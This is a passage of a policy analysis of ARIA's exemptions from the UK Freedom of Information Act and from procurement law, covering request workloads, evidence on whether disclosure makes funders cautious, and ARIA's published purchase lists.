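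Democracy for Sale's August 2024 request about funding recipients shows how a dispute adds to the work. ARIA had to review its refusal, answer questions from the ICO and send information to the newsletter on three dates. It also consulted funded applicants about what was commercially sensitive and wrote a defence of its proposed redactions, which the ICO accepted in March 2025, more than seven months after the request. Much of this effort went on deciding whether the EIR applied. That question would have mattered far less if FOIA had covered ARIA, because the agency would have had to deal with the request under one law or the other.

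The sums are small compared with ARIA's budget. In 2025–26 ARIA spent £10.4 million on staff and £13.3 million on other operating costs. The £7,500 is about 0.03% of the £23.7 million total.

But the £25 rate is too low for ARIA. Its headcount grew from 53 to 86 over the year. If it averaged 70 staff working 1,650 hours each, an hour of staff time cost about £90. At that rate, the 300 hours cost £27,000, or about 0.1% of running costs. If "the past few months" meant three months and the work had continued at that pace all year, it would have filled about three-quarters of a full-time job.

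### What the figure leaves out

The 300 hours could overstate the work that an ordinary FOIA request would bring, because the EIR have no fixed cost limit. ARIA's *Other enquiries* says that ARIA will answer within 20 working days, or 40 if the request is particularly complex, and may charge for staff time, but it gives no number of hours after which ARIA can refuse. Public bodies can refuse EIR requests that are "manifestly unreasonable", but they have to justify each refusal individually. Under FOIA, ARIA could have told some of these requesters to narrow their requests.

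One controversial programme, Exploring Climate Cooling, also drew nearly all the requests. It funds research into ways of cooling the planet, such as reflecting sunlight, and 18 of the 20 listed requests concern geoengineering, cloud seeding or other experiments in the atmosphere. Some people believed that ARIA was already spraying chemicals over their towns, and one asked how often it flew planes over Stockport. A programme on plant genetics or computer hardware is unlikely to cause this sort of alarm.

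The figure is too low in another respect, because FOIA would cover much more than the environment. People could ask ARIA about salaries, expenses, rejected applications, AI grants and its dealings with ministers.

FOIA's limit also would not cap the total time a request takes. It covers time spent finding and extracting information, but not time spent reading it, consulting the people it concerns or weighing the public interest. Warren Seddon, the ICO's director of freedom of information, told the Procedure Committee that the limit worked well because the regulator could check estimates of the time needed to find and extract information. He said the limit would become very difficult to police if it also covered "thinking time".

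### A range for ARIA

The table gives a range for the extra work under FOIA. It uses the research councils' 48 requests a year and then about three times as many, to allow for ARIA's novelty and for growth in requests since 2018. For each number, it assumes that a request takes an average of either 18 hours or 50, the higher of the two estimates from the EIR. Staff time costs £90 an hour.

| Requests a year | Hours per request | Full-time jobs | Yearly cost | Share of 2025–26 running costs |
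|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 | 0.5 | £78,000 | 0.3% |
| 48 | 50 | 1.5 | £216,000 | 0.9% |
| 150 | 18 | 1.6 | £243,000 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 50 | 4.5 | £675,000 | 2.8% |

The workload in the last row would be a real burden, taking up four or five people out of 86. But it assumes that every request is as demanding as the first wave of EIR requests, and later ones were often much simpler. ARIA answered a question about cloud seeding in four days. Its reply to a question about how it was meeting its legal duty on biodiversity, *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025), was a short explanation with its annual report enclosed. That requester then asked for an internal review, so even an easy request can create more work. Still, 18 hours is probably too high for an average, and the most likely result is about one extra job or less.

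The total also doesn't show how unevenly the work would fall. All six requests from spring 2025 arrived within six weeks and concerned experiments on the climate or atmosphere. ARIA's lawyers and communications staff could do some of the work, but the rest would fall on the people running the programme. A few hundred hours would be a nuisance if spread across the agency, but could delay a programme if they came from its director and a couple of colleagues just as they were launching it. Ministers would have had a better case if they had argued this instead of predicting that requests would swamp the whole agency.

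Some of the work also exists already, because people who cannot request information from ARIA can request it from other public bodies. Browne warned in 2021 that they would send their requests to the sponsor department, where answering could take even more time. Callanan said that people needed no invitation from him to do that. In May 2025 the Scottish Government received a request about ARIA's climate research and replied two weeks later, according to its *Advanced Research and Innovation Agency’s (ARIA) Exploring Climate Change Programme* (2025).

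The exemption may itself prompt some requests. In another exchange with the same title, ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025), the person who asked about cloud seeding wrote that ARIA's exemption from FOI "implies there is something which the public should be kept ignorant of". A month later, somebody else used an EIR request to ask why ARIA was exempt.

### Requests written with AI

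Lord Watts's worry about AI-generated requests has gained evidence since he raised it. Ben Worthy, a political scientist at Birkbeck, University of London, surveyed freedom-of-information officers in local government in January 2025 and again in January 2026. He told the Procedure Committee that their estimate of the share of requests written with some AI help had risen from 5% to 11%. These are officers' impressions, since requesters don't have to declare that they used AI. The officers found that such requests tended to be more complicated and to need more correspondence, though some thought AI had made requests clearer.

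Complaints have grown faster. The ICO received 10,713 in the 2025–26 financial year, up 40% from 7,639 the year before, and expected just under 12,000 in the next. Seddon said complaints had previously grown by 20% to 25% every five years. He thought AI was probably the cause, partly because chatbots give people the confidence to challenge a refusal, but he admitted he had no hard proof. For ARIA, the growth in complaints may matter more than the number of requests. The August 2024 request took so much time because the requester took it to the ICO.

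Changes in the total number of requests are harder to interpret. Central government and the other bodies that the Cabinet Office monitors received about 94,000 in the latest year, according to the same committee's evidence. The Institute for Government, a think tank, puts the usual total at 30,000 to 38,000 a year, but it counts only departments, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth. US federal agencies processed 1,635,055 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 9% more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary*. MuckRock (2026), a US website that helps people file requests, attributed the growth there partly to technology that makes requests easier to send, but also to heavier use by companies and advocacy groups.

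FOIA's rule on vexatious requests already lets public bodies refuse requests far smaller than the flood of questions Watts imagined. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request for Microsoft Teams messages that linked to an article about the technology secretary's use of ChatGPT, along with six hours of the conversations that followed, saying that this one request would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on its resources.

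ARIA's exemption from FOIA also does not protect it from AI-written requests under the EIR. People could have sent these all along, but ARIA lists only 13 requests that arrived after Vallance's answer to Watts, about two a month until January 2026. The latest response on the list is dated 6 February 2026, although the same page includes news from August 2026. Either interest has faded or ARIA has stopped adding to the list. AI could still cause a sudden rush of requests, but it does not seem to have done so yet.

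### Ways to reduce the load

Publishing more in advance would help most with the kind of request ARIA already gets. People have repeatedly asked where its outdoor experiments would take place, what substances they would release and who had assessed the risks. In January 2026 one requester asked for a register of these details for each project. If ARIA published one online, it could answer many of these questions with a link. FOIA also exempts information that people can easily get elsewhere. Alex Parsons of mySociety told the Procedure Committee that putting answers online discourages repeated questions and helps people who would never have asked. UKRI's *Make a freedom of information (FOI) request* directs people to UKRI's publication scheme and to Gateway to Research, which covers the research UKRI supports, before they make a request.

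ARIA could also share a request-handling team with its sponsor department. Eirian Walsh Atkins, the Cabinet Office's deputy director for freedom of information, told the committee that some departments have one central team that handles requests from start to finish. The Cabinet Office receives about 2,500 requests a year, so 48 more would add about 2% to the workload of a team handling that many. A shared team could log requests, track deadlines and draft refusals, so ARIA would not need to train its own specialists. ARIA already uses outside companies for some of its operations, so this arrangement would not be unusual for it.

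The drawback is that the department's officials might read the candid notes of programme directors, whom Parliament wanted to keep at a distance from ministers. ARIA could avoid this by sharing a team with UKRI instead, or by making the decisions on sensitive documents itself. Either way, its own staff would still have to find the documents, so a shared team would save less time on difficult requests than on easy ones.

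Better search software could cut that part of the work, as Parsons pointed out, and an agency with a chief AI scientist is well placed to try it. The government could also lower the cost limit, which officials have reportedly discussed. A lower limit would reduce ARIA's workload, but it would also let every other public body refuse more requests.

In 2021 Viscount Stansgate told ministers he would be happy for them to provide for a later review of whether FOIA had made life very difficult for ARIA. A couple of years of real requests would have been better evidence than any forecast. But given the limits on removing bodies from FOIA's list, a genuine trial would probably need an Act that let ministers end it.

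## Testing whether disclosure makes research funders cautious

Answering freedom-of-information requests would probably require about one extra employee at ARIA, so the case for the exemption depends more on how disclosure might change the agency's choices. Supporters of insulation, which means protecting an agency's decisions from day-to-day outside pressure, argue that officials will fund safe projects if they expect outsiders to scrutinise their work. Economists have a theory of when this should happen, and there is some evidence on whether it does.

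### Deliberations, reasons and results

A funder can disclose its deliberations while a decision is pending, for example by releasing a programme director's emails comparing two applicants. It can explain its reasons once it has decided. It can also publish who received money, how much they got and what came of the research. A funder could publish every grant and result while keeping its internal arguments private, so a reason for protecting the emails does not necessarily justify keeping the grants secret.

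### Prat's model of the conformist expert

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, described a case in which an employer loses by seeing more of what an employee does, although economists had generally assumed that the employer gains.

In his model, an expert chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong. The expert may be able or ordinary, and nobody, including the expert, knows which. The expert has a private hunch about the right action, and able experts have better hunches. The expert cares only about reputation, meaning the employer's estimate of the chance that the expert is able. The employer wants good decisions, but also wants to learn which experts are able so as to decide whom to keep.

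If the employer sees only whether the choice succeeded, the expert can best look capable by being right, and so follows the hunch. If the employer also sees the choice itself, the expert can look capable by choosing what capable people usually choose. When this temptation is strong enough, experts ignore their hunches. The employer then gets worse decisions and learns nothing about anyone's ability, because every expert makes the same choice.

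This example is invented, but its proportions come from Prat's numerical illustration. Eighty programme directors, half of them able and half ordinary, each choose between a conventional project and an unusual one. Only one of the two would work, and in half the cases it is the unusual one. Able directors' hunches are always right when the conventional project would work, but only half the time when the unusual one would. Ordinary directors' hunches are right half the time in both cases. If all 80 follow their hunches, the results are as follows.

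| Choice and result | Able directors | Ordinary directors | Chance that such a director is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional project works | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Conventional project fails | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Unusual project works | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Unusual project fails | 0 | 10 | 0% |

When the 80 directors follow their hunches, 50 fund a project that works. But anyone who can see both the choice and the result will think as highly of a director whose conventional project failed as of one whose unusual project succeeded. A director with a hunch in favour of the unusual project will therefore look better by funding the conventional one. If they all do this, only 40 projects work. If outsiders could see only whether a project worked, they would think a successful director was 60% likely to be able and an unsuccessful one 33% likely. Directors would then follow their hunches, and 50 projects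 would work again.

Secrecy helps here only because able directors are much better at judging conventional projects than unusual ones. Prat calculates how far that gap must narrow before the problem disappears. In the example, able directors would follow their hunches even if the employer could see their choices, provided they were right at least 75% of the time when the unusual project was the better one. Disclosure would then do no harm and would help the employer identify able directors.

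Prat also argues that an action should stay private until its consequences are visible. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure", he writes, so an employer who cannot yet see the results has more reason not to look at the employee's choices. In support, he notes that all of the 30 or more countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. His source was Maurice Frankel, who later campaigned against ARIA's exemption.

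### How well the model fits ARIA

ARIA resembles Prat's model in some respects. Its programme directors are on fixed terms, so they will need other jobs, and their projects may take many years to succeed or fail. But in the model the harm comes from disclosing the choice itself, and ARIA already publishes the names of those it funds, so keeping it outside FOIA does not remove that pressure. FOIA would mainly add access to the reasoning, which always stays private in the model. Good notes could even protect a director whose unusual project failed, by showing that the decision to fund it was sensible at the time, though directors might also start writing their notes for an audience.

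Conformity in the model also need not mean caution, because experts copy whatever people expect able experts to do. At an agency set up to fund long shots, people may expect the best directors to back strange ideas. Publicity could then push directors to fund strange projects they privately doubt.

Openness about results has its own risk. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting an employer see the consequences of an employee's decisions can leave the employer worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Research often meets that condition. A project with a one-in-ten chance of transforming a field may be worth more than one with a nine-in-ten chance of a modest advance, but a director judged by the number of successes will choose the modest one. Publishing a simple success rate could therefore encourage at ARIA the caution that ministers feared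 FOIA would cause.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Prat later helped to test the theory on real officials. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the Federal Open Market Committee, whose 19 members set US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Members learned in October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones.

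The researchers compared the four years before and after this discovery, using software to count words and sort them by topic. In the debate on setting interest rates, the average member spoke 30% more words afterwards but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and the meetings did become more scripted.

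But other things changed in the same period, such as staff starting to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore also compared newcomers, who still had reputations to make, with colleagues who had 20 more years' experience in the Federal Reserve. Anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally would not change the difference between the two groups. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than veterans, as a percentage of the average before publication.

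| Behaviour | Newcomers' change relative to veterans |
|---|---|
| Numbers quoted when reviewing the economy | +48% |
| Statements in the interest-rate debate | −34% |
| Questions in the interest-rate debate | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting from the chair | +3.5% |
| Influence on the topics the chair raised at the next meeting | +2% to +12%, depending on the measure |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and argued less. Because others took up more of the newcomers' themes, Hansen and colleagues think the benefit of better preparation was at least as great as the harm from conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but influential themes can still be mistaken, and they did not test whether interest-rate decisions improved. The result on dissent is also fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when they used an earlier hand-coded record of who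 had disagreed.

Transcripts also miss any argument that moves elsewhere. Calomiris (2020, *Cato Journal*) says that members began to negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. By his count, the Washington-based governors cast 204 of the committee's 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only four of 76 from 1994 to 2013. Publication may not be the only cause of the drop, since Greenspan's committee already had a strong custom of consensus. Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left the governors out, so the governors' private talks with the chair probably don't explain those results.

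The Federal Reserve publishes nearly every word with the speaker's name attached, whereas under FOIA ARIA would release documents only if somebody asked and no exemption applied. But a FOIA request can arrive the day after a decision, while the Fed's transcripts come out five years later. Interest-rate setters also look at much the same data and respond to a proposal from the chair, while ARIA's programme directors select their own projects. The study is good evidence that disclosure can make discussion stiffer, particularly among people new to the job, as many of ARIA's directors are, but it gives no reason to hide spending or results.

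### Civil servants and the chilling effect

British research on FOIA has looked mainly at candour and record-keeping. For *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government*, a study that ran from January 2007 to June 2009, Hazell, Worthy and Glover interviewed officials, surveyed people who had made requests, and analysed press stories and appeal rulings. They concluded that FOIA had made government more open and accountable but had not improved its decisions or increased public understanding, trust or participation. They also looked for damage to five features of central government, including its effectiveness, and found none.

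*The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall*, an article from a two-year study, similarly concluded that the feared chilling effect on candour and records had not appeared, and that FOIA was too weak "to do much good or much ill".

Interviews are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. An official who has stopped writing frank notes in order to frustrate requests has good reason not to tell a researcher, and someone who now drops odd ideas a little sooner may not have noticed the change. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2012) summarised evidence from the same research unit at University College London that advice had not suffered, but that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee could not conclude "with any certainty" that FOIA had caused a chilling effect, according to Democratic Audit's *The Governments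 Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion*. The later *Independent Freedom of Information Commission Report*, written for the government, found no evidence that the right of access needed restricting.

Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, wrote that there was still no sign of a chilling effect on officials, who expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. He added that public bodies had not sharply increased their use of the exemptions for policy and frank advice. This second point is weak evidence, because officials who had stopped writing frank notes would have fewer to withhold.

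Worthy did see signs of a chill among senior politicians. An inquiry in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately failed to keep records of meetings in order to frustrate freedom-of-information requests. Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting messages because a request could cover them.

These cases show people hiding records, but they don't show that FOIA made their decisions more timid. An agency could keep worse notes but fund equally bold research. Worse notes would still do harm, because auditors and ARIA's later staff need good ones. ARIA's programme directors are probably more like officials than ministers, because they don't face elections. This fits the ICO's view, in its ruling on the government's evidence for the exemption, that a chilling effect was not a significant risk.

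### What happened when a funder tolerated failure

The best evidence of effects on research itself comes from a study of funding rules. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011) compared two ways of funding biology research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, funds scientists for about five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists it drops get two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, normally funds a defined project for three to five years and is much less forgiving at renewal.

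The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom would have depended on NIH grants. After removing people with no good match in the other group, they had 69 institute scientists and 348 prizewinners. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the institute's scientists, and measured how each person's output changed.

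In the study's preferred estimates, the institute's support increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and papers among the most-cited 1% in their field by 97%. The difference took four or five years to appear. The institute's scientists also moved into newer topics and had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. These flops make it less likely that the institute had picked people who were going to succeed anyway, though the study was not a randomised trial and can't rule this out. The institute's scientists had generous budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants.

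This supports ARIA's statutory freedom to back projects that may fail, but the study did not test secrecy. The institute's scientists had to defend five of their papers before a panel of eminent outsiders and received detailed criticism. The institute gave them time before judging them, as Prat's argument about timing also implies it should. ARIA can give its researchers time in the same way, whether or not FOIA applies to it.

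### Funders that already answer requests

The NIH and DARPA are both subject to US freedom-of-information law. Azoulay and colleagues describe the NIH's review panels as notoriously averse to risk, but ministers admired DARPA for its boldness. The two agencies differ much more in who chooses the projects and how they treat failure, and those differences probably explain the NIH's caution better than disclosure does.

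In Britain, John Womersley's warning about bad headlines drew on his time running a research council, but nobody seems to have measured whether the councils became more cautious after FOIA requests began in January 2005. The claim that FOIA makes research funders timid is therefore plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by comparing the novelty of projects that the councils funded before and after that date, using the same kind of keyword data as Azoulay and colleagues, and checking the trend against that of a private charity such as the Wellcome Trust.

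### The protection that FOIA would already give

Critics of ARIA's exemption reply that FOIA already protects unpublished research and candid advice. Sir Alan Beith, who chaired the Justice Committee, made a similar point about government as a whole in a statement on the committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2012). He said the Act's existing provisions, properly used, were enough to maintain a "safe space" for discussion at the highest levels. If ARIA were subject to the Act, it could rely on the Act's exemption for frank advice while a decision was pending.

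That protection becomes less certain once ARIA has made the decision, because the public interest in privacy usually weakens then. Under Prat's argument, a director's choice would stay private until the results are in, possibly years later. A similar delay might make sense for notes on individual applicants. If ministers listed ARIA under FOIA, they could exclude such notes, and ARIA could then publish its reasons voluntarily after a fixed delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts.

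## Judging the exemption from procurement law

Procurement law restricts a public body's decisions more directly than FOIA does, because it governs how the body chooses its suppliers. Ministers defended ARIA's exemption from procurement law mainly on the grounds that it would let the agency act quickly.

### What the law asks of a public buyer

A public body that wants to spend more than a set amount on goods, services or building works must normally advertise the contract, follow a fixed procedure for choosing between bidders and treat them all equally, according to Keating Chambers' *Public Procurement in the UK* (2023). That guide describes the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. The *Procurement Act 2023* replaced them in February 2025 but keeps the same general approach. A body can sign a contract above the threshold only after a competition, under a framework (a standing agreement with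 suppliers chosen earlier), or by direct award (without a competition) in circumstances the Act specifies. For a central government body buying ordinary goods or services, the threshold is about £140,000 including VAT.

The body must usually publish a notice of its decision and wait eight working days before it signs the contract. A losing bidder who thinks the body broke the rules can sue, and a claim made during those eight days normally stops the body from signing until a court allows it.

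Research grants mostly fall outside procurement law, because a funder that awards a grant is supporting somebody else's work, not buying something for itself. UKRI can therefore award grants without a tender, but has to follow procurement law when it buys computers. Many contracts for research services are exempt too. The Procurement Act 2023 lists the types of contract it exempts, and the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* explains that the rules would be inappropriate or unsuitable for them.

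### How the law leaves ARIA out

The 2015 regulations already excluded the monarch acting in a private capacity from their definition of "contracting authorities". Paragraph 17 of Schedule 3 to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* extended this exclusion to ARIA by adding the words "or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency" to the end of the definition. It also amended the separate Scottish regulations. Both changes took effect on 25 January 2023.

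Section 2(5)(c) of the *Procurement Act 2023* now lists ARIA as an excluded authority, along with the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ. The exclusion extends to any body that ARIA manages or controls. Devolved Scottish authorities are also on the list, but Scotland has its own procurement rules.

Ministers never claimed that ARIA had a reason to keep its suppliers secret, as intelligence agencies obviously do. In a debate on the bill that became the 2023 Act, Lord Fox complained that ARIA was "able to procure in secret" and asked why people should not know who sold it electricity (Parallel Parliament's *Procurement Bill [HL] Debate*). ARIA publishes a good deal about its purchases, but procurement law doesn't require it to.

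This exemption would probably be harder to reverse than the one from FOIA, because Parliament wrote it into an Act.

### Speed and equipment

When the government introduced the ARIA bill, Kwasi Kwarteng promised to strip back red tape and let scientists invest "at speeds like never before", according to Computer Weekly's *Parliament bill to create the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2021). Lord Callanan told peers in December 2021 that an open tender could take two to three months, which might delay an important investment or prevent it (Hansard). He also wanted ARIA to be free to hire expert advisers, and to buy research equipment quickly if owning it would attract partners or speed up a project.

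These are real advantages, but the ordinary rules were less rigid than Callanan implied. They let a public body award a contract without competition in an emergency, or when only one supplier could provide what it needed, which is often true of specialised equipment. Many short consultancy contracts are too small for the full rules to apply.

Callanan also argued that ARIA would fund research differently. He expected it to commission work in pursuit of its own goals, often by contract, whereas traditional funders award grants, which procurement law does not cover. Lord Clement-Jones called this circular. The argument makes more sense as a plea for equal treatment. If a university can receive a grant without a tender, a company doing similar research should not need one just because its agreement is called a contract. Callanan acknowledged that research contracts already had an exemption,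 but wanted more flexibility than it gave. His argument could justify a wider exemption for research, but it does not justify exempting ARIA's contracts for legal services, IT support and public relations.

Both sides cited DARPA. Callanan said it could use "other transactions", a type of agreement outside standard US contracting rules, while Labour said it was subject to procurement rules. Both were partly right. According to DARPA's *Contracts Management*, its procurement contracts follow the federal rules, but it can also use grants and other transactions, which help it work with organisations that seldom deal with the government. ARIA's exemption is broader because it covers everything ARIA buys, whereas DARPA's freedom depends on the type of agreement.

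### The fear of favouritism

In April 2021 Chi Onwurah, Labour's shadow science minister, warned of "privileged access and contracts for mates" at ARIA, according to LabourList's *New research agency risks becoming front for “sleaze in science”, says Labour*. Newspapers were then widely reporting David Cameron's lobbying for the finance firm Greensill Capital, and texts in which Boris Johnson told James Dyson that he had fixed a tax problem.

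Critics were also thinking of the pandemic "VIP lane", in which officials gave priority to suppliers of protective equipment that ministers, MPs and peers had recommended. In November 2022 Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Procurement Bill to prevent another one (Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2022)).

The VIP lane complicates both sides' arguments. The health department was subject to procurement law when it ran the lane, so the law did not prevent favouritism. But in January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane was unlawful because it treated suppliers unequally. Campaigners had brought that case under procurement regulations, which they could not have used against ARIA because it is exempt from them.

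Callanan responded to the charge of cronyism by saying that ARIA's managers would make purchases independently of ministers. This makes it harder for ministers to do favours for their friends, but ARIA's executives and programme directors could still favour their own friends and former colleagues.

### An amendment without a vote, and a promised audit

In the Lords, Labour first tried to bring ARIA under procurement law as part of its amendment on FOIA. Peers split that amendment in two for the next stage (Hansard). Baroness Noakes, a Conservative, objected that the procurement amendment would contradict another part of the bill and left out the Scottish regulations. Baroness Chapman said Labour remained unhappy about procurement but that FOIA was its priority.

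After the FOIA amendment lost by eight votes on 14 December 2021, the Deputy Speaker called the procurement amendment. Lord Clement-Jones began to talk about a different amendment, on dissolving ARIA, and she corrected him. He then did not move the procurement amendment, so the House never voted on it (Hansard).

In return for the exemption, ministers promised that an independent auditor would report every year on ARIA's procurement. Callanan told peers of this "non-legislative commitment" in November 2021 (Hansard) and repeated it on the day of the vote.

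DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) does not mention the promised yearly report on purchasing, although it would be the natural place for it. The agreement sets out how the agency and its sponsor department work together, and provides for internal audit and for the NAO's audit of the accounts. It was due to be reviewed and updated by January 2026, but in June 2026 its web page, DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), still gave April 2023 as the date of the last update.

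Mazars, an accountancy firm that ARIA had hired as its internal auditor, reviewed the agency's purchasing in its first accounting period, which ended in March 2024. According to ARIA, Mazars rated the purchasing "Substantial Assurance". This is some evidence that the early controls were sound. But Mazars reported to ARIA's own audit committee, and the annual report gives the rating without the firm's findings. Ministers promised a report every year, so readers can check whether the promise is kept by looking for a review of purchasing in each later annual report.

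### How ARIA buys

ARIA's own procurement policy resembles the law in outline. According to ARIA's *Supply to us*, it uses open competition by default, considers and justifies any departure from it, and awards contracts without competition "by exception". The policy does not specify who must approve an exception, and it does not commit ARIA to publishing the reasons.

ARIA put a large contract for IT support out to tender, much as other public bodies do. Its *Managed IT Service RFP* (2025) gives 40% of the marks for the bidder's approach to the service, and 20% each for experience, resources and cost. ARIA advertised the contract on the government's tender website in September 2025, gave bidders about seven weeks to reply and expected to choose a winner on 12 December. Those three months match the delay that Callanan had called incompatible with ARIA's agility, but they are sensible for office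 IT, which is seldom urgent.

ARIA had advertised on the same website before. In 2023, its *Request for Proposal for Reporting Design* invited firms to design its first corporate plan and annual report, and told them that the agency was exempt from procurement law. A 2024 notice for IT support also said that the rules did not apply. The 2025 notice uses the Procurement Act's standard form and calls ARIA a "contracting authority", but does not mention the exemption. A bidder who read only that notice could easily think that the Act protected them.

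### What the purchase lists show

Every three months ARIA lists the contracts and grants it has signed or expects to award, generally those worth at least £25,000, which is far below the procurement threshold. The lists also include large payments and any amendment that raises a contract's original value by more than half.

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists 54 awards that the agency signed between April and June 2025. The table groups them by type.

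| Type of award | Number | Total value | Would procurement law normally apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 39 | £104.4 million | No |
| Research contracts | 11 | £21.8 million | Often not, because of the exemption for research services |
| Letter of intent for research | 1 | £44,099 | Often not, for the same reason |
| Coaching and temporary staff | 3 | £381,100 | Yes, if the contract is above the threshold |

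ARIA labelled 53 of the 54 awards "competition", but for research this usually means a call for proposals. Only three of the awards were ordinary purchases, so the list shows little about how ARIA buys ordinary services. Two were team coaching contracts, for £183,000 and £126,100, both awarded by competition. ARIA chose the third supplier, a temporary staff agency, through a "market assessment" and a request for quotations. None of the 54 entries describes a purchase of research equipment, the example that Callanan had emphasised.

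By value, ordinary purchases made up only 0.3% of these awards. That share was unusually low, because ARIA was also planning competitions for a £2 million communications contract and £1 million of legal services. It paid its existing communications firm, Milltown Partners, £448,879 over the same three months. Even so, most of ARIA's money goes to research that procurement law would hardly apply to.

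Seven of the awards, worth £3.4 million, were for Safeguarded AI. The universities of Warwick and Edinburgh received grants, while companies and non-profit organisations received contracts or, in one case, a letter of intent. For example, the forecasting company Metaculus won a 13-month contract for £497,156. The list describes the work only as "Research and Development", so readers must look elsewhere to learn what Metaculus agreed to produce.

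Several direct awards in other lists were small. In February 2024 ARIA hired an unnamed leadership coach for £25,200 without a competition (ARIA, 2024). It planned to appoint an adviser on neurotechnology for £30,000 in the same way (ARIA, 2026) and to buy Granola, a transcription tool, for £35,000 (ARIA, 2026). All three awards were well below the threshold above which the Procurement Act would have required a full competition.

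The label "market assessment" is more of a problem. ARIA used it both for a £30,000 consultant and for a £3.1 million contract with partners for its Enduring Atmospheric Platforms programme. ARIA's published purchasing principles do not define the term, which could mean a thorough comparison of many firms or a quick look at two. For a £3.1 million contract, a body subject to the Act would have to hold a competition, use a framework, show that the contract was exempt or cite a legal ground for a direct award. ARIA planned a competition for £8.3 million of work by partners on a brain technology programme, and the lists give no reason for the difference.

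ARIA also planned to use a framework run by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying organisation, for a £450,000 travel contract (ARIA, 2025). Other public bodies can do the same, so the ordinary rules do not always mean a slow tender.

### What outsiders cannot learn or challenge

Some purchases are hard to follow from one list to the next. ARIA planned to commission a £200,000 forecast of progress in AI and robotics, starting in June 2025, but had not yet decided how to choose the supplier (ARIA, 2025). No matching contract appears among the awards for April to June. ARIA may have delayed, changed or dropped the purchase.

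A data consultant's contract began at £22,800, too little to be listed among the signed contracts. It appears in the list for April to June 2025 only because ARIA raised it to £50,000. ARIA withheld the consultant's name, as it does for individuals, and the entry does not record whether anyone else could compete for the work.

ARIA's spending on events is another example. ARIA (2024) expected to pay £96,000 for a company to run its events. After a competition, it signed a contract with Be-good events for £90,000 before VAT. In May 2025 it paid £263,413 for venue hire to Be Good Limited, which may be the same firm. That payment could have covered an extension, a new contract or the cost of the venues themselves, but the lists do not link payments to contracts.

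The advance estimates can also be misleading. The IT contract was listed at £1.5 million including VAT, but its value in the tender notice was £3.6 million, because the notice also counted extra projects, software and hardware.

None of this suggests that ARIA did anything improper, but the lists omit how many firms bid, how ARIA scored them and why it made an exception to open competition. Much procurement transparency is optional for ARIA, although the speaker who introduced new procurement regulations in the Lords in March 2026 called transparency "not optional" (Westminster Brief's *Procurement (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026)).

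A losing bidder has few remedies. It can complain to ARIA or ask a court for judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully. But judicial review is a difficult way to contest a commercial decision, and the bidder could not rely on the Procurement Act's duties or its automatic pause on signing the contract. The Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate other complaints about ARIA, but generally not those about commercial contracts.

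The government's case is therefore much stronger for research than for office services. Parliament could apply the Procurement Act to ARIA but exempt its research contracts and any equipment it needs for them. ARIA already runs competitions for its large office contracts, so the main new drawback would be the risk of a losing bidder suing and delaying a purchase. If ministers thought that risk too great for a small agency, they could instead ask ARIA to publish its reasons whenever it spends more than the usual threshold without an open competition.

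## Finding information about ARIA without the Freedom of Information Act

ARIA's purchase lists show who received public money, but seldom what the recipients promised in return or why ARIA chose them. The table lists other places to look, in the order that usually saves time.

| Route | Usual wait | Appeal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's own publications | None | None | ARIA decides what to publish |
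| EIR request to ARIA | 20 working days, or 40 if complex | Internal review, then ICO, then tribunal | Covers only environmental information |
| FOIA request to ARIA's sponsor department | 20 working days, or longer if the public-interest test applies | Internal review, then ICO, then tribunal | Covers only what the department holds |
| FOIA request to a university that ARIA funds | 20 working days, or longer if the public-interest test applies | Internal review, then ICO, then tribunal | Misses companies and most non-profit organisations |
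| Question through an MP or peer | One to two weeks for a written answer | None | The minister decides how fully to answer |

### ARIA's own publications

ARIA publishes most of the material on its website voluntarily. For each programme, it publishes a thesis in which the programme director explains what the programme will attempt, then a call for proposals, and later a page on the projects it has funded.

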